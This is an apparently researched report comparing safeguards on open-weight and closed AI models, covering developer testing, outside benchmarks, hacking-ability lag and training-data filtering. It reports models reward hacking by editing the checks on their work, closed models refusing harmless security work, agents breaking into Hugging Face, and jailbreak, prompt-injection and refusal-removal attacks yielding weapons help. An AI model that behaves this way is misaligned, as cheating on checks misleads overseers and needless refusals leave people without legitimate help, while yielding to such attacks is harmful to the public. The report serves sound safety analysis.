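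Even in that case, someone could defend the release for its value to security work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because closed models had mistaken its work for an attack and refused to help, CBS News reports. Meta's tests showed how often its hosted product refused harmless security work. The benefit is real and is a reason to accept some risk, but it does not show that the risk is low.

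### Meta and the European Code

Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, had suggested that the EU's approach to regulation was flawed, TechCentral.ie reports. Meta therefore did not take on the Code's commitment to test safeguards against fine-tuning attacks. It is still subject to the AI Act and has to show by other means that it complies.

Meta has publicly met at least one of the Act's duties by publishing a summary of Muse Spark's training content, which it last updated on 8 July 2026, according to AI Accountability Lab's *Muse Spark* (2026). The lab scored the document section at 72% for transparency but only 48% for usefulness. The update came three months before the open release, so it is unclear whether Meta has written a summary for Muse Spark Open.

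The licence for Muse Spark Open probably does not qualify for the Act's open-source exemptions, for the same reason that Mistral's doesn't. By the same rough formula as for Large 4, Muse Spark Open would cross the EU's threshold for systemic risk after training on about 40 trillion tokens. The number Meta used is unconfirmed, but even if it was lower, the Commission could still designate the model as posing systemic risk, and Meta's own high-risk finding would be relevant evidence.

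The Commission can demand documents from Meta even though the company did not sign the Code, so it could find out whether Meta has fine-tuning results for Muse Spark Open and request any that exist.

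## Surveys of release practice and outside tests of released models

Reviewers who compared many companies' releases found that developers rarely publish tests suited to open weights. In outside tests, open-weight models often resist attacks less well than the best closed models, but some closed models do about as badly, so open weights alone do not explain the results. In hacking ability, the best open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months. This limits how long a company can contain a dangerous ability by keeping the model on its own servers.

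### RAND's review of 37 model families

In May 2026, RAND, an American research organisation, published *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a review by Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues of how developers had evaluated open-weight models released from 2025 to April 2026. The reviewers argue that most evaluation practices were designed for closed models and miss risks specific to open ones. They proposed four "proportional evaluation" approaches and checked 37 model families against them. One family met all four, and most met none.

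At least 19 families therefore met none of the four, and at most 17 met some but not all. In its summary, RAND does not name the successful family, explain how the reviewers chose the 37, or give a count for each approach. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an obvious but unconfirmed candidate, because OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker might and had outsiders review the method.

A single successful family could not show that companies that also have closed models are more careful. If, hypothetically, 10 of the 37 families came from such companies, there would be a 27% chance that the successful family was one of them even if having closed models made no difference. The 17 or fewer families that met some of the approaches could support a better comparison if someone sorted them by developer.

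Google published no malicious fine-tuning test for Gemma 4, and Meta deliberately left one out for Code World Model. Both companies had closed models by April 2026, so having closed models does not guarantee that a developer's tests will be suited to open weights.

A document review also cannot detect unpublished tests, so RAND's count may understate how much testing developers do. If Google tested Gemma 4 for severe risks and kept the results private, a reviewer would have to score the model as untested. But the count is a fair measure of what outsiders can check, because a company deciding whether to build on Gemma cannot use results it has never seen.

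*Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports that safety practices differ widely between developers and between countries, and that there is no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models openly. The Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) compares eight companies and reports that neither gpt-oss nor Gemma had tamper-resistant safeguards, which are protections meant to survive further training. At the time, OpenAI let customers fine-tune some hosted models, including GPT-4.1 and o4-mini.

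According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and two other companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of these frameworks still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

### Gray Swan's tests

Testers can observe how a model behaves regardless of what its developer has published. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It covers open and closed models with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. The company keeps the test questions private to keep them out of training data.

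One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model cheats to complete a task, for example by changing the program that checks its work. The score is the share of runs in which the model cheated, averaged over 25 ordinary scenarios. The table combines figures from the tracker and from the news site iAfrica, which drew on TechCrunch's reporting.

| Closed model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
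|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst on this benchmark. But the models in the table are all closed, and Google's range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so keeping the weights private does not make a model behave well.

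The difference was larger for prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, prompt injection succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If each attack had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 0.2% for Argon and 17% for Nemotron.

In November, Gray Swan also held a public competition, in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break models whose names they did not know. They succeeded in 2.8% of attempts. The hardest model to break was OpenAI's closed GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and the easiest was again Nemotron, at 11.4%. These two are the extremes of a ranking of 24 models, so they do not show how a typical open model compares with a typical closed one.

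Two further benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist jailbreak attempts to get help with chemical or biological weapons. Gray Swan has run each on 54 models. A single attempt succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological ones. For Gemini 4 Neon, the figures were 5.7% and 6.2%. iAfrica reports that safeguards in both areas weakened under sustained pressure.

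The company says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, which gives it a business relationship with a developer it ranks. Nvidia's model came last in both prompt injection and the November competition, so there is no sign that the relationship helped Nvidia.

### Weak safeguards on closed models

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports an even wider spread among four closed models. FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, combined more than 60 publicly known jailbreak techniques into 1,500 attacks on each model. It was looking for "universal" jailbreaks, which it defined as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemistry.

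They found 448 against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 249 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI puts the cost for the other two models at more than $14,200. Google and OpenAI could both have run the same kinds of filter on their servers, so the difference reflects how much protection each had built or how well it worked.

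Cisco, a networking and security company, has tested open-weight and closed models in separate studies. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models and found serious weaknesses in all of them. Attacks that continued over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts, and more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large 2. Cisco later tested 15 closed models, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The success rate of attacks in long conversations ranged from about 8% against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88% against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, and was 73% against Gemini 3 Pro.

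The most vulnerable closed model was therefore almost as easy to break as the most vulnerable open one. A setting could matter as much as the choice of model, since attacks on Grok succeeded roughly half as often when Cisco turned on the model's reasoning mode.

NBC News used a jailbreak to ask OpenAI's open and hosted models for help with weapons, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Models Caught Handing Out Weapons Instructions*. Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. The two gpt-oss models gave explicit answers to 97.2% of 250 harmful queries. GPT-5-mini, a small hosted model, complied 49% of the time, and GPT-5 refused in all 20 tests. With so few tests, GPT-5's true failure rate could still have been as high as about 14%.

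Access could explain these results, because both hosted models did better than gpt-oss. Capability could also explain them, because the small hosted model did much worse than the large one. NBC News found that o4-mini, another hosted model, also consistently agreed to dangerous requests. OpenAI had reported that gpt-oss resisted known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, and both did badly in NBC's tests.

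Developers also differ in their budgets, customers, legal duties and the age of their models, and any of these could affect a comparison between open and closed models. A better test would run the same attacks on one set of weights twice, once through the developer's service and once on a private machine. The difference between the two scores would show how much protection the service adds. Mistral Large 4 would suit this test because it is available both ways.

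### What testers found in GLM-5.2

Z.ai, a Chinese company, published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished testing it three weeks later and judged that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release (CAISI, 2026). Z.ai also hosts the model.

The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking tasks and on biology tasks that could serve harmless or harmful ends. It found the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in ability, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which cites TechCrunch. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI could not complete the hacking benchmark with it. The number of tasks, how SaferAI ran GLM-5.2 and who funded the work are unconfirmed.

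CAISI found that GLM-5.2 would help an AI agent develop cyberattacks and that it blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but that it may be more resistant to jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models CAISI had tested. The biology results are compatible with SaferAI's, because a model may refuse an openly sensitive question and still carry out a laboratory task whose purpose is unclear.

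SaferAI's comparison shows what an ordinary user could get from each model. It shows little about why the models differ, because Claude's refusals could come from its weights, Anthropic's filters or both. If the refusals came mostly from the filters, a leaked copy of Claude might be almost as compliant as GLM-5.2.

### Which results apply to a downloaded copy

How Gray Swan ran the open-weight models on its tracker is unconfirmed. If it used a hosted service with filters, its misuse results overstate how well a downloaded copy is protected. CAISI used only prompts in its jailbreak tests of GLM-5.2, and warns that people who host the model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

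SaferAI's result is an exception. The model it tested refused nothing, so downloaded copies cannot refuse less, and the finding applies to them wherever SaferAI ran the model.

People running a copy of an open model may also have no reason to weaken its safeguards. Prompt injection and reward hacking mostly harm the model's own user, who would want to keep any trained resistance to them. Zico Kolter, co-founder and chief scientist of Gray Swan, argues that a company hosting an open model needs to know it has "reasonable alignment built in". Because of Nemotron's poor result, honest businesses that use it would have to add their own protection against injected instructions.

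Removing refusals can also make a model less capable. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* describes abliteration as uncertain in the largest models and often damaging to their performance. Developers can measure how much ability remains by testing a model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that scored about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 tasks, which ranged from those a technically trained beginner could solve to those that take an expert. The open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well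 as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

AISI also used simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. The attack on one network has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released seven months earlier and was not the leading closed model even then. AISI considers these results weaker evidence than those from individual tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no defenders.

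Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists further estimates from Epoch, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

| Source and date | Ability measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests of models from January to September 2025 | hacking | 6–10 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | general | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | hacking | 4–7 months |
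| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6–7 months |

The hacking estimates show no clear trend. The institute found a shorter lag than in 2025, but Epoch's later figure, for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, is at the top of the institute's new range. The two organisations used different tests, so the increase may not be real.

Trained refusals are unlikely to have inflated the lag in these figures. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI asked again. AISI did not run the open models through their developers' own services, so filters on those services could not have affected the scores. AISI thinks that, if anything, it slightly underestimated what the open models could do, because it did not tune its methods to them.

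### How long a hosted safeguard can contain a danger

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities followed after four to seven months, it would appear between early January and early April 2027, and none of OpenAI's safeguards would apply to it. Z.ai, DeepSeek or another company could release such a model even if OpenAI published nothing.

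The lag could also grow. AISI says two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen. It also says its results do not predict whether open models will match them. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so by Epoch's estimate of the lag, it was about as capable as the best closed models from January or February, before those advances. On that estimate, no open-weight model had caught up with April's closed models by mid-October.

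Even so, GLM-5.3 can already do serious damage. Epoch AI gave it published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users, and the model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai was concerned enough about the model's hacking ability to delay the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. That delay resembles Mistral's 23-day preview of Large 4, and both are short compared with the lag.

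The months before open models catch up mainly help defenders who can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws first. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives some defenders that access. People disagree about whether defenders can repair enough flaws in that time. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. According to The Next Web, Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't.

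Government reviews may also miss open-weight releases. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risk covers certain closed frontier models but reportedly does not yet cover open ones. A review could therefore lead a company to add filters to a hosted model, while an equally capable open-weight model released months later gets no review.

Once an ability is available in an open-weight model, it usually becomes cheaper to use. A full run on one of the institute's simulated networks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with the less capable DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. The largest open models still need rented or expensive machines, but smaller models may soon match them. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the best AI systems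 within a year.

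## Safeguards that stay in the weights

After a developer publishes a model's weights, it can still rely on refusal training, filtering of the training data, and training meant to make the model hard to alter. Refusal training is easy to remove. The effects of filtering have lasted much longer in experiments, at least for biology, but the most detailed evidence comes from small models. Developers also publish safety classifiers as separate open-weight models, which have no effect unless the person running the main model runs them too.

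### How long refusals last

A downloaded copy of gpt-oss refuses harmful requests until someone removes the refusals. OpenAI removed them from its own copy before the release, and outsiders soon published altered copies. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the guardrails deliberately removed have appeared since its release, and that Hugging Face holds thousands of such versions of advanced open-weight models. These counts don't measure how completely each copy lost its refusals or how capable it remained.

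A single good copy can be enough. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe four kinds of people who might misuse a model, from ordinary users with ready-made tools to groups with as much money and expertise as a developer. The ordinary users can simply download what a skilled team has altered. (The framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2.)

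Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets eroded a model's safety training. A hospital that trains a downloaded model on its own records might make it less cautious, and would have to repeat the safety tests to find out.

Refusal training stops some casual misuse, but the AI company Thinking Machines writes in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that it cannot treat refusals as a durable safeguard for an open release. The company trained versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss, and found that these versions were no more dangerous than existing open-weight models.

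### Leaving hazardous material out of the training data

If a model has never learned a dangerous subject, an attacker cannot get that knowledge from it by removing its refusals. The attacker has to teach it the subject, which requires suitable training material.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested how well this works by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varying how they filtered the training data. They chose biological knowledge that is harmless in itself but related to weapons, to avoid handling dangerous material.

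The filter first checked each document against a list of 6,178 scientific terms that occur often in papers on the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. The strong version of the filter discarded the rest. The lighter version did the same for most of the training, but in the final phase, which contained more scientific text, it passed the flagged documents to a small classifier that readmitted those it classified as harmless. In that phase, the strong filter discarded 9.4% of the documents and the lighter one 5.0%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training, even when the researchers used the classifier throughout.

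The table shows the results in per cent. In the second test, the model has to judge each answer without seeing the others.

| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Lighter filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Weapons-related biology, answers shown separately | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, general academic knowledge | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1 | 55.5 | 57.9 |

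Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. On the multiple-choice test, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above that level and the filtered models scored 9 to 10 points above it, so filtering removed roughly half of the apparent knowledge. On the test that presented each answer separately, the filtered models scored close to chance. Some of their remaining score above chance on the multiple-choice test may come from skill at taking tests. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original version of that test, and O'Brien and colleagues had to remove many questions that models could answer from the options alone.

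The filters hardly changed general ability, but they were imprecise. In the researchers' own checks, the list of terms caught about 98% of the documents on the unwanted subject, but 42% to 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. A developer that used the strong version of the filter would lose a good deal of ordinary biology text.

### Hostile training and missing information

The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on the subject they had filtered out, using 305 million tokens in 10,000 steps (adjustments of the weights). The material included papers the test's creators had used to write its questions, so it suited the attack unusually well. The filtered models resisted this training far better than models with safeguards added afterwards. Other researchers had usually undone such safeguards within a few hundred steps.

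In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is a small attack, taking about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, or $170 at an illustrative price of five dollars per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run thousands. They expect the main obstacle to be good training material, because the original dataset and its test questions cost more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would take more expertise to assemble. That cost might deter a lone novice, but it would be within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for an attacker on gpt-oss. It is unknown how much material an attacker would need.

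The filtered models could also use information they had never learned if it was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked each one with and without the summary. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. A filter therefore gives less protection when a model can search the web or read a user's documents.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that the model adds little, because a person who can find the information with a search tool could read it without the model. This argument is fair for a single fact, but less convincing for someone who finds ten technical papers and needs a model to explain how they fit together.

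They also tried to strengthen the filter by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers from the hostile training to include mistakes, then mixing the results into the final phase of a model's initial training. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous subject. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

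Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar benefit in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025). When they removed information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, the model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33%, measured relative to chance, and its useful abilities remained. The drop is somewhat smaller than in O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but the two teams used different tests.

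### gpt-oss, and why biology is easier than hacking

OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's training data for harmful content, particularly about hazardous biology. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes this filtering as ineffective, citing OpenAI's own study of the model. The published scores are consistent with that, since gpt-oss without its refusals did about as well on practical biology knowledge as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Qwen3 Thinking.

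The disappointing result may be due to how OpenAI filtered the data. Casper and colleagues suggest that success could depend on such details, but they could not check because developers often don't report how much data they removed. Another possibility is that OpenAI aimed its filter at a narrow set of dangerous documents, while its tests measure laboratory knowledge that also appears in thousands of harmless ones. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out a whole scientific field tends to produce lasting ignorance, but that filtering out a niche topic does not.

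Biology suits the method because much of the relevant knowledge consists of particular findings. Thinking Machines argues that a model learns details such as protocols, reagents and experimental conditions from specific documents and would struggle to infer them by general reasoning. The company treats this as a hypothesis, since a sufficiently capable model might infer information missing from its training data.

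Hacking depends more on general skill. A model that can read code, spot mistakes and use a command line has most of what it needs to attack software, and a developer cannot remove those abilities without ruining the model as a programming assistant. Defenders also use the same knowledge as attackers, and Casper and colleagues list this overlap as an unsolved problem.

Filtering training data also seems to work poorly for shaping a model's general behaviour. Other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text, and some of the resulting models became easier to jailbreak. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model doesn't need precise knowledge to produce abuse or try to comply with a harmful request. A developer would therefore still need refusal training after filtering.

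### Training meant to resist tampering

Some safety methods modify a finished model to make its dangerous knowledge hard to reach. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal signals while other text leaves them unchanged. It worked about as well as filtering in O'Brien and colleagues' ordinary tests. Unlike filtering, it also stopped models from using hazardous information supplied in the prompt.

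But circuit breaking quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models gained no dangerous knowledge from the same training. Combining the two methods gave better protection against several attacks, but every model's safeguards failed when the researchers both fine-tuned it on the dangerous subject and put the answer in the prompt.

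Unlearning methods, which try to make a finished model forget a subject, have a similar weakness. Tse and colleagues cite research showing that these methods tend to hide knowledge rather than erase it, and that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has defeated some of the best ones. Because the knowledge is still in the weights, an attacker needs far less material to recover it than to teach it to the model from scratch.

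It is hard to say which method is best because researchers have tested their methods against different attacks and measured success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests and applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, including some with added defences.

The Future of Life Institute found no protection of this kind in gpt-oss or Gemma, and whether Muse Spark Open has any is unconfirmed.

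### Dangerous knowledge in a removable part

A newer method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), puts the dangerous knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can delete. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), who worked at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

Before training, the researchers add a small module of extra weights to every layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology, for example, it uses both its general weights and the virology modules, but the training mostly changes the modules. The virology knowledge collects in those modules, so deleting them removes most of it.

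In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million weights on general text and four sensitive subjects (virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code). Deleting a module worked nearly as well as never training on the subject, and held up about as well under hostile fine-tuning. When they tested an unlearning method for comparison, the model recovered almost all of the lost ability. GRAM also worked better than filtering when half of the training documents had no subject label.

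A company with both open-weight and hosted models could use this to train one model, publish it without its sensitive modules and keep the full version on its own servers. Four modules would give it 16 (2⁴) possible versions. A simpler approach did about as well in the main experiment. The researchers trained a model on filtered data, then taught it the sensitive subjects through small add-ons, which a developer could also leave out of the download.

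The largest model in the experiments had 5 billion weights, less than a twentieth of gpt-oss-120b. Roland and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text but did not test them on real tasks, so the good result for cybersecurity does not show that a model without that module would be bad at hacking. As the models grew, those without a module fell further behind models trained on everything, which is encouraging. But safety thresholds concern absolute ability, and the larger models were still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones.

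In July 2026, Anthropic named modular training as one of the promising ways to make open-weight models safer. It also called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

### What researchers still do not know

Casper and colleagues list sixteen open technical problems for open-weight models. They accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical aim is to make tampering too expensive for most attackers. They ask whether data filtering works in languages other than English, for images as well as text, and for larger models, which may learn a subject from the few documents a filter misses. They also ask whether a model could develop a dangerous ability from harmless documents alone.

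The experiments are slow and costly, because a developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run. O'Brien and colleagues spent $476,000 on computing to train their small models. Repeating a run at the size of gpt-oss-120b would cost millions, which helps explain why outsiders have not compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a model that large.

Tse and colleagues want developers' risk assessments to report more uncertainty about the residual risk of an open-weight model than about the same model behind an API, because nobody can be sure how long a weight-level safeguard will last. They also recommend measuring how much more dangerous a model becomes without its safeguards, and cite evidence that this difference increases with model size. A developer that has tested only a small model cannot assume the same result for a larger one.

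Hardware might eventually help. Tse and colleagues mention schemes that encrypt a model's weights so that only authorised machines can run or modify it, but no one has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model. This protection would also make the model less open, since users would need someone else's permission to run it.

### Safety classifiers as optional parts

OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard and Google publishes ShieldGemma to help others filter a model's inputs and outputs. Thinking Machines notes that OpenAI made gpt-oss-safeguard by fine-tuning gpt-oss to classify text according to a written policy. Mistral's Shieldstral has a similar purpose.

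A company that runs a chatbot on gpt-oss could use gpt-oss-safeguard to check messages and answers against its own rules.

Anyone can download these classifiers, but they are provider-side safeguards. Casper and colleagues say such filters are very valuable to release with a model but trivial to disable.

These safeguards are most useful to people who want them. Tse and colleagues expect them to prevent accidents, deter unsophisticated misusers and give smaller companies a starting point for their own protections. But if those companies rely on a public classifier, an attacker can download it too and practise getting past it in private, which isn't possible with OpenAI's hosted filters.

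### Would hosted models gain from the same measures?

Data filtering could make hosted models safer. Provider-side classifiers miss some attacks, and a jailbreak that gets past them is less harmful if the model lacks the knowledge to answer. Stolen weights are also less harmful without that knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues add that a model which still seems to lack the knowledge after hostile fine-tuning gives its developer better evidence of safety than one that merely refuses.

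The main drawback of filtering is that legitimate users, such as vaccine researchers, need some of the missing knowledge. A filtered model can still use information in its prompt. This is a weakness in an open-weight model, but it would let a hosted provider connect the model to a specialist database for vetted users only. With GRAM, the provider could switch on the virology module for an approved laboratory and leave it off for everyone else. Both options require the provider to control who uses the model.

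Some hosted models already use filtered data. OpenAI built its filters for GPT-4o and later reused them for gpt-oss. Meta filtered the training data for Muse Spark when the model was still closed, but its biological and chemical risk remained high before other safeguards were applied. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had mentioned filtering, but no developer had given precise details of what it removed or how it checked the result. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Google, Mistral or Meta trains its hosted models to resist tampering.

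The benefit would be uneven for OpenAI's newest models. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High in biology and chemistry, where filtering is most likely to work, and Critical in cybersecurity, where it is least likely to. Anthropic warns that some abilities with both harmless and harmful uses may be too bound up with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly. If hacking is one of them, OpenAI will have to keep relying on filters, monitoring and identity checks to control it.

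## Does the business model decide which safeguards are used?

A developer's income influences which models it publishes, and influences the licences even more, but it does not decide most of the safeguards. Nobody is in a position to monitor a downloaded copy, whatever the developer earns. Income does not explain the differences in testing either. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker might, while Google published no such test of Gemma 4, although both companies sell hosted models and could afford the work.

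### What each explanation predicts

Explanations based on access, capability and money lead to different predictions about OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Meta. If access alone determines the safeguards, all four companies will use filters, monitoring and account bans on the models they host but lose these safeguards when people download a model. They will also test a model at least as thoroughly before publishing its weights as before hosting it, because they cannot repair it once the weights are published.

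If a model's capability decided which safeguards were used, OpenAI and Google would do little safety work on gpt-oss and Gemma, while Mistral and Meta would test Large 4 and Muse Spark Open as thoroughly as equally capable hosted models.

A company's business model could affect its safeguards in two ways. Revenue from customers pays for filters and the staff who run them, and a company that sells access to a model may lose business if anyone can download it. If the risk of losing business drives release decisions, OpenAI and Google would publish only models that do not compete with their paid ones, and Mistral would keep Large 4 closed because it sells hosting. Meta would have published its best models while it earned its money elsewhere, and stopped once it began charging for access.

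### How the predictions hold up

The access explanation correctly accounts for all the safeguards that run on a server, but it is wrong about testing. Of the four developers, only OpenAI is known to have tested a model with malicious fine-tuning before publishing the weights.

Capability explains why OpenAI added safeguards to its hosted models as they became more dangerous, and it may explain Google's light treatment of Gemma. It does not explain why gpt-oss got such a demanding test, since gpt-oss was generally no better than o3, which OpenAI had rated below High. Meta's choices are even harder to explain by capability, since it published more than 150 pages on the hosted Muse Spark in April but may have published no safety results for the later version it released with open weights in October.

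Open-weight models can nearly match closed ones on some tests. In Mozilla's comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8. The gap was much larger on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, where Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 41%. Most of the scores in the comparison come from the models' developers. Because the gap varies by task, a developer that justifies lighter testing by citing a model's limited capability has to measure that capability in the area where the model could be dangerous.

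The idea that companies keep models closed to protect sales fits OpenAI and Google, whose open models are no substitute for their flagships. It does not fit Mistral, which published its largest model. It seems to fit Meta. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue because the company did not rely on selling access to models (Fortune, 2025). Two years later, Meta was selling access and keeping its strongest models closed. But Meta promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 only five days after launching it as a closed model (Patience, 2026, *Meta Reopens Its Models*). A company concerned only with protecting sales would have waited longer.

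Income from selling access to a model does not guarantee good safeguards either. xAI sells access to Grok, yet FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for Grok than for any other model it tested.

Under a more flexible version of the money explanation, a company gives a model away when it expects to gain more in some other way. This could explain Mistral's and Meta's releases, but it could also explain almost any other release, so it needs evidence about what each company gains.

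### What the open models earn

OpenAI gets no licence fees from gpt-oss, because Apache 2.0 lets anyone host it for free. Its reasons for publishing the model seem to have been at least partly competitive. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek released R1, Altman wrote on Reddit that he thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source and needed a different strategy. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing strategy was not the company's highest priority. That April, PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable* linked OpenAI's plan for an open model to the growing popularity of Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral's models.

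The same article dates OpenAI's turn to proprietary models from Microsoft's first investment of $1 billion. That suggests a commercial motive, but OpenAI had already held back the full version of GPT-2 in February 2019, five months before the investment, because it feared misuse. OpenAI probably had both motives, and the investment made it more profitable to be cautious about releasing models.

Google can earn money from open-weight models that other companies train. Its cloud business offers Muse Spark Open, according to TechCentral.ie. Gemma can bring developers to the same cloud without replacing Gemini. Google's earnings from either model are unconfirmed.

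Mistral can charge for hosting Large 4, for private deployments on customers' own machines, and for licences that let other companies host the model. The revenue from each is unconfirmed. Mistral may lose less hosting business than expected by publishing the weights, because the model is hard to run. All the examples in its model card use eight graphics processors, news.at reports, and many customers would rather pay someone who already has them.

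Open weights also help Mistral sell its models, because customers keep their access even if a developer changes its policies, as Pierre Stock told Reuters, according to Arab 48. But for the same reason, Mistral loses the safeguard of withdrawing a model from a customer who misuses it.

Meta earns money and collects data from its hosted models, but it gets neither when someone runs a private copy. Vercel's *Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor* describes a version of Muse Spark 1.2 that has the same weights but costs much less. In exchange for the lower price, Meta may use customers' inputs and outputs to train its models.

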